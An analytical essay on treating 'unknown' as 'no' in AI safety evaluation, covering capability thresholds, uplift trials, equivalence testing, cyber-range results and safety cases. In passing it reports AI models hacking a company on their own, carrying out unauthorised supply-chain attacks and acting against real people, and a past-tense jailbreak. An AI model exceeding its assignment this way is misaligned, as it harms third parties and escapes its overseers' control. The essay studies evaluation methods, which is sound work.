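Mary has high grades, so she is eligible. Brit belongs to a minority, but the school has no record of Brit's grades. David has fair grades and does not belong to a minority, and no rule covers such students. The school therefore interviews Brit and David. If it had made the closed-world assumption about eligibility, it would have rejected both without interviewing them.

An interview could settle Brit's case because the school can ask about the missing grades. The school already has every fact about David that its rules use, so an interview would not settle his case, and someone has to decide the policy for students like him.

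AI developers can face both kinds of uncertainty. If nobody has tested whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory, the developer lacks data, as the school does with Brit. But suppose the developer's threshold is that the model "significantly" helps beginners, and a very large trial shows that it makes them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The developer then knows how much the model helps but may still not know whether that counts as "significantly", and more testing would not resolve this.

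The interview rule needs correcting when the record contains an "or". Suppose an electrician knows that fuse a or fuse b has blown, and inspects any fuse that the program can prove neither blown nor intact. In one possible set of conclusions, a has blown and the electrician should inspect b. In the other, b has blown and the electrician should inspect a. Neither inspection appears in both sets, so the program does not definitely recommend either. Gelfond (1994), in *Logic programming and reasoning with incomplete information*, added an operator for "known to be true". The electrician can then follow a rule to inspect every fuse that is neither known to have blown nor known to be intact, and so checks both.

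### Releasing a model when the answer is "unknown"

The careless crossing rule has a counterpart for AI models:

```
release :- not dangerous.
```

A developer that followed this rule could release a model that nobody had tested, and skipping tests would make release more likely. The three safer rules carry over as well:

```
release   :- ¬dangerous.
withhold  :- dangerous.
test_more :- not dangerous, not ¬dangerous.
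```

Developers have another option that the walker does not, which is to go ahead with extra protection:

```
safeguards :- not ¬dangerous.
```

The double negative means "unless someone has shown that the model is not dangerous", so the rule applies both to models known to be dangerous and to models nobody is sure about.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 had this form. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had to apply stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific background in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had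 done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks, but that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's announcement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, contains both "no" and "unknown" answers. Anthropic ruled out that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3 and that Opus 4 needed the even stricter ASL-4. It wrote that it could not clearly rule out the ASL-3 risks for Opus 4, although it had been able to for every previous model.

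Treating "unknown" as "yes" imposed a fairly small burden in this case. Anthropic added classifiers that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of weapons-related content, which took moderately more computing power and sometimes interfered with legitimate questions. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic could relax the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

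Other thresholds have become harder to rule out too. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. It had already promised to publish sabotage risk reports for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 despite the negative verdict. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful "no", because outsiders can see the argument about risk even if the verdict on capability is wrong.

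Because Anthropic now relies more on an overall assessment of risk, outsiders may find it harder to tell whether a release decision rests on evidence that a safety problem is absent ("no") or only on a failure to find one ("unknown").

### A difference that is not significant

To show that a model gives people no dangerous help, a developer can run a trial where one group has the model and another does not. Statisticians then calculate a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model made no difference. By convention, the result is "significant" if P is below 5%. If the result is not significant, the trial has not shown a difference. Many researchers go further and conclude that there is none, which is the step from "not p" to ¬p.

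Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, criticised doctors for calling trials "negative" when they showed no significant difference between treatments. One such trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

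That trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the researchers were looking for existed, and a test at the 5% level has the same chance if there is no difference. The likelihood ratio for "not significant" was therefore about 1, so the slogan in Altman and Bland's title holds for this trial, though it is wrong for any test that is more likely to find a problem when one exists than when none does.

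Equivalence testing is the proper tool for showing that a difference is too small to matter. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains it with invented data on the heart rates of red deer when they are walking and when they are rutting. The researchers decide beforehand that a difference of less than 10 beats per minute would not be meaningful. An ordinary test gives P = 0.245, so they have not shown a difference. They then run two more tests:

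1. Can they reject the possibility that the difference is above +10? P = 0.003, so they can.
2. Can they reject the possibility that it is below −10? P = 0.01, so they can.

The researchers may now conclude that any difference is too small to matter. If the last P value had been 0.437, the data would have been inconclusive, and they would have needed more deer. They could do the same check more quickly by calculating a 90% confidence interval, a range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, and seeing whether all of it lies between −10 and +10.

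For a dangerous capability, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the concern is that a model might make people better at producing weapons. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests whenever a study of harmful uplift finds no significant effect. They also want such studies to be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect of concern, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They give a fivefold increase in performance as an example of such an effect. That threshold seems high for weapons, since a model that quadrupled the number of people able to make one could pass.

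### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a summer 2025 test of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence but used materials chosen to be safe. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

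Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

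Whether the trial rules out a worrying effect depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. The planned rates differ by a factor of 2.15, which is inside the interval, so the data do not exclude a relative effect as large as the one the researchers set out to find. The planned rates also differ by almost 22 percentage points, but the completion counts are compatible with an increase of only about 7 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models would not have enabled a large share of novices to complete the tasks in eight weeks, but poor evidence that they would not have doubled a small share. Such a doubling may be the more important effect to rule out for a weapon that one person could use to kill thousands.

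The result of an equivalence test is similarly mixed. The trial passes with the fivefold margin that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example, because 2.62 is well below 5. It fails with a twofold margin, even on a 90% interval, whose upper end would be roughly 2.2. Researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling when AI makes no difference, assuming that 6.6% succeed.

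Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks gave a best estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a report that the trial "found no uplift" omits the trial's best estimate of a modest uplift.

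Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion". This is fair if "substantially" means by tens of percentage points, but too strong if a doubling also counts as substantial. They also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A more skilful user might have got more help, and so might a beginner with one of the stronger models released since.

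### Who has to prove what

A regulator might forbid the release of any general-purpose model until its developer proves that the model has no dangerous capabilities. The developer could object that no one can prove this. Altman and Bland write that "we can never prove the absence of a relation", and the number of possible prompts and tools makes the task even harder for AI. Such a rule would keep harmless models off the market along with dangerous ones.

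Altman and Bland also give an example of how withholding something useful can do harm. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients, only five found a significant effect, but combining all the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Because most of the individual trials were not significant, doctors were slow to recognize the value of the main drug, and some patients who could have lived presumably died.

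The developer's objection is a good reason not to demand certainty, but the regulator can ask for less. An equivalence test can show that a difference is probably smaller than a stated limit, without proving that it is zero. A regulator could likewise require evidence that a model increases a novice's chance of success by less than some factor, or that its harm rate is below some level. The two sides would then have to argue about the limit, which is a more useful dispute because they can test whether a model meets it.

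They would also have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Small trials seldom find significant differences, so a developer benefits from running one if the model may be released unless someone shows that it is dangerous. If the developer must instead show that the effect is below the limit, a small trial fails because its interval is wide, which gives the developer a reason to run a large one. This is a strong argument for placing the burden of proof on developers, who also have the best access to their models. It is less convincing for minor products, because a trial with 1,000 people could cost more than the product is worth, although the housing office could meet the burden in an afternoon by reading its 40 fixed replies.

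Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it. When public health is at stake, however, they question whether a lack of evidence of harm justifies doing nothing. One of the examples they gave in August 1995 was BSE. The British government did not acknowledge its probable link to human disease until the following year.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on what each mistake would cost. Here is an invented example in which safeguards prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model:

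| Decision | Cost if the model is dangerous | Cost if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 1,000 | 0 |
| Release with safeguards | 100 | 1 |
| Withhold | 0 | 20 |

Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The expected costs are:

> without safeguards: 1,000p
>
> with safeguards: 100p + (1 − p)
>
> withheld: 20(1 − p)

Releasing the model without safeguards has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 0.11%, and withholding it has the lowest if *p* is above about 16%. Between those values, releasing it with safeguards is best. With these losses, the developer needs very strong evidence of safety to leave the safeguards out, but it can release the model with safeguards without proof that the model is safe. If the model could do little damage, the same test results might justify releasing it without safeguards.

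The calculation depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half the harm, the developer should withhold the model once *p* exceeded about 3.7%. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous would therefore be fit for release only with the better safeguards.

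## When a claim of absence has to be withdrawn

A correct mathematical proof stays correct however much people learn later. Logicians call this kind of reasoning monotonic, which means that adding facts never removes a conclusion. Negation as failure is nonmonotonic, and Apt and Bol need only one rule to show it:

```
p :- q.
```

The program contains no facts, so the search for p fails and "not p" follows. If a programmer then adds the fact `q.`, p has a proof and "not p" no longer follows, although nobody deleted anything. Adding p itself would have the same effect.

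Suppose testers conclude that a chatbot won't give instructions for making a nerve agent, because it refused all their requests, but they never tried putting the request in the past tense. They have to withdraw that conclusion when somebody else tries it and gets the instructions.

A new fact can remove a conclusion only if the program had previously counted that fact as false, as it did with q. Under the closed-world assumption, a program without negation counts every variable-free atomic statement as either proved or false, and adding one it could already prove changes nothing. Likewise, a company's claim that its chatbot will not give the instructions depends on many smaller negative claims, one for every attack that might have worked, and the company has probably never written most of them down.

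Apt and Bol distinguish two uses of nonmonotonic reasoning. In static use, the information is complete and programmers leave out the negatives only to save space. The railway could in theory print every hour at which no train leaves for York. In dynamic use, the information is incomplete, and the program jumps to a conclusion that it may have to give up. The standard example concerns a bird called Tweety:

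```
bird(tweety).
flies(X) :- bird(X), \+ abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The program cannot prove that Tweety is a penguin, so it concludes that Tweety is not abnormal and can fly. If someone adds `penguin(tweety).`, the program can no longer conclude that Tweety can fly. That positive conclusion depended on a negative one, as a decision to release a model often does.

When an evaluation finds no safety problems in a general-purpose model, treating them as absent is a dynamic use of the closed-world assumption, because the developer does not know what the model will never do. The static use, which leaves out known negatives to save space, applies to the housing office that has read all 40 of its chatbot's possible replies and therefore knows what the chatbot will never write.

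### New evidence and new models

Suppose a railway clerk tells a passenger in December that no train leaves for York at noon, and in January the passenger sees one leave. If the railway added the train at New Year, the clerk was right. If the train had been running all along, the clerk was wrong. Evaluators have to make the same distinction when a dangerous capability turns up after a clean result:

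| What happens | Same model? | What it shows about the old claim |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody finds a new attack | Yes | It was false, if it covered attacks of that kind |
| Somebody gives the model better tools or more computing at run time | Yes | It was false, if it covered those tools and that much computing |
| Somebody fine-tunes a copy | Partly | It was false only if it covered retrained copies |
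| The developer releases a new version | No | Nothing directly, but it does not carry over to the new version |
| The model causes harm in actual use | Depends on the version | It was false if the same version did what the claim excluded |

Fine-tuning is an awkward case because whether it refutes a claim of absence depends on how broad the claim is. A thief who retrains stolen weights until the model crosses a threshold refutes the claim that it stays below that threshold whatever tools or training anybody uses, but not the narrower claim that people cannot misuse it through the developer's website.

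Evidence about a single model can undermine a broad reading of a clean result, as happened with GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI models had hacked another company on their own (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). OpenAI later built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assignment when the task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. But on 28 September, less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI reported that in its own simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

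Both results can be right, because the tests were different. OpenAI can still report 0.0% on its own test, but anyone who concluded from that figure that the model stays within its assignment would have to withdraw the conclusion.

### Two networks, eight months apart

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help. One, The Last Ones, is the company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. It is weakly defended and has a planted route for attackers to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours for the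 whole attack.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The result was therefore poor evidence about the skill the range was designed to measure.

*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. If the April checkpoint also had ten attempts, luck probably doesn't explain the difference, because a model with a 30% success rate would fail all ten only 2.8% of the time. On The Last Ones, the improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck.

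The April checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, and that result still holds for that checkpoint. But a later checkpoint with the same name did complete it, so the claim "Mythos Preview cannot complete Cooling Tower" would have become false. Evaluators can avoid this by naming the exact version they tested.

In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

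| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and internet access, and that no security team was watching the network. AISI also mistakenly gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no login details, so they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

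These results refute any general claim that current models cannot compromise a hardened network unless somebody has planted a route. They also show that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, was wrong to expect the range "to hold for a lot longer". They contradict few careful reports, because careful evaluators had not claimed much. In April, AISI wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. That is still unknown, because it was other models that succeeded on Zero Energy. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability, so it had no claim of absence to withdraw when it later rated the model Critical.

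GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is still a valid result, and the other models' success makes it more informative. A network with no planted route might have had no way in, and then even a highly capable model would have failed. The two Astra models served as positive controls by showing that an attacker could succeed. AISI notes, however, that Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. If Sol had twelve attempts, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, its true success rate under the same conditions could still be as high as 22%.

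The lack of internet access also weakens the evidence from Sol's failure. AISI had given models internet access in earlier tests because a real attacker would have it. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after models used this access to act against real people, an incident it reported in August. Safer testing can therefore make a failure harder to interpret. The lack of access does not cast doubt on the Astra models' successes, since they succeeded without it.

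Two other negative claims do not have to be withdrawn. Because the safeguards were off, the results do not show that members of the public can use GPT-6.2 Astra in this way. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any "Elite" challenges. However, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate on "Hard" challenges from 17% to 39%, so the Elite result may not hold for its successors.

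### Inability arguments

Unless somebody has recorded what each claim depends on, a developer can't tell which claims new information affects. A safety case can serve as that record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes a safety case as a "through-life document", which engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. A system card that nobody updates after release cannot serve the same purpose.

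The inability argument is the kind of safety case closest to a claim of absence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) credits it to two groups led by Clymer and Goemans. The developer's main claim is that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer divides this claim into capability limits, often called red lines, and presents evidence that the model has crossed none of them. The paper's own version is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that such an argument would be sufficient even for near-term systems.

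Goemans and colleagues worked out a version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They begin with risk models, derive proxy tasks from them, define the settings in which to test the model, and connect these to the results. Applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Zero Energy, an invented argument of this kind might run:

1. The harm to prevent is that an unskilled criminal uses the model to take over a well-defended company network.
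2. A model that could do this could also take over Zero Energy.
3. A model that could take over Zero Energy would do so with the tools, tokens and time that AISI allowed.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol never did.
5. So GPT-5.6 Sol does not enable this harm.

Steps 2 and 3 together form the premise that the search would have found the capability if it were there. Writing them separately makes each easier to challenge. Step 2 fails if the model could trick a company's employees into giving it their passwords, because Zero Energy has no real users to trick. Step 3 fails if the model needed more tokens. Step 1 also leaves out poorly defended networks, which a model might attack successfully even if it never solved Zero Energy.

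Google DeepMind argued that its model was unable to scheme, and Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1 and new weapons has a similar form. Such inability arguments tend not to last, because each new model may cross a limit that the previous one did not. After OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was incapable of serious cyberattacks, so it had to rely on safeguards and restricted access.

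### Doubts as part of the argument

Safety engineers use "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim, or the evidence or reasoning behind it. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a claim without showing that it is false. If somebody gave GPT-5.6 Sol ten times as many tokens and it took over Zero Energy, that would rebut the conclusion in step 5. If the logs showed that a software fault had ended its runs early, that would only undercut the conclusion.

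The developer should withdraw a claim of absence and replace it with "yes" after a rebuttal or "unknown" after an undercutting defeater. The researchers who repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation undercut Meta's claim but did not rebut it, because the claim was still true.

In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Gupta, Bloomfield, Rushby and colleagues check arguments of this kind with negation as failure. Their illustration is a father who must decide whether a student called Tim is a safe enough driver to take his son to a football game. Tim has no accidents on his official record, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that nobody reported. A much simplified program for this case could be:

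```
licensed(tim).
safe_driver(X) :- licensed(X), \+ accident(X).
```

The program concludes that Tim is a safe driver. When somebody reads the testimonial and adds `accident(tim).`, the conclusion disappears.

In the first of their method's two main steps, the researchers divide every statement in the argument into an object, a property and an environment. For a drone they studied, these were the drone's software, its fitness for purpose and the conditions in which it was meant to fly. The environment matters because evidence from one setting may not support a claim about another, as when Tim's licence comes from a different state. For an AI model, the environment would include its tools, its token limit and whether its safeguards were on.

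The researchers then translate the statements into answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. Lierler explains that for basic programs, any atomic statement missing from such a set counts as false. Their solver, s(CASP), works backwards from a query, much as Prolog does, to try to prove the main claim from the evidence. If it fails, people can use its explanation to repair the argument and rerun the check. The researchers report trying their wider approach on case studies from aviation and nuclear power.

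To see what this kind of checking can miss, consider a small invented program about doubts:

```
supported(sol_unable).
holds(C) :- supported(C), \+ defeated(C).
defeated(C) :- doubt(C, D), \+ answered(D).
```

A claim holds if it has support and no unanswered doubt. At first, the program accepts the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol cannot take over the network. If a reviewer adds `doubt(sol_unable, too_few_tokens).`, the program no longer accepts it. If AISI repeats the test with a larger token limit and the model still fails, somebody can add `answered(too_few_tokens).`, and the program accepts the claim again.

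Negation as failure has opposite effects on missing evidence and missing doubts. When evidence is missing, the checker cannot prove the claim and alerts the developer, so any mistake is a cautious one. But if nobody has recorded a doubt, the checker assumes there is none and accepts the claim, so a developer who never looked for doubts would pass most easily. Murugesan and colleagues recommend actively looking for defeaters by writing counterclaims and whole opposing cases, a search as open-ended as red-teaming. Their software can check whether an argument is coherent, but it cannot detect that the most important objection is missing.

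### Rules for testing again

A developer that waits for someone to refute its claim may wait too long, so some policies have set dates or other triggers for new tests. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The time-based rules are useful because people can get better at using a model while its weights stay the same.

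In cybersecurity, a claim that models lack a capability can go out of date within six months. AISI measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that leading models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At the new rate, the length grows 5.9-fold in a year instead of 2.8-fold. Much of this growth comes from new models, so it affects the claim "no model can do this" more than a claim about one version. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

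The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, covers most of the triggers in the table above. Developers that sign it agree to update a model's safety report if they have good reason to think that something has seriously undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. The examples include further training, new tools, more computing at run time, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. Including better evaluation methods covers undercutting defeaters, since a better method can show that the old test was too weak even if the model still fails. Signatories also agree to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

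The Code also asks developers to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their case would no longer hold. Developers cannot list attacks that nobody has invented, but if a model failed within a limit of 100 million tokens and was still improving when it reached that limit, its developer can foresee that somebody will try a billion.
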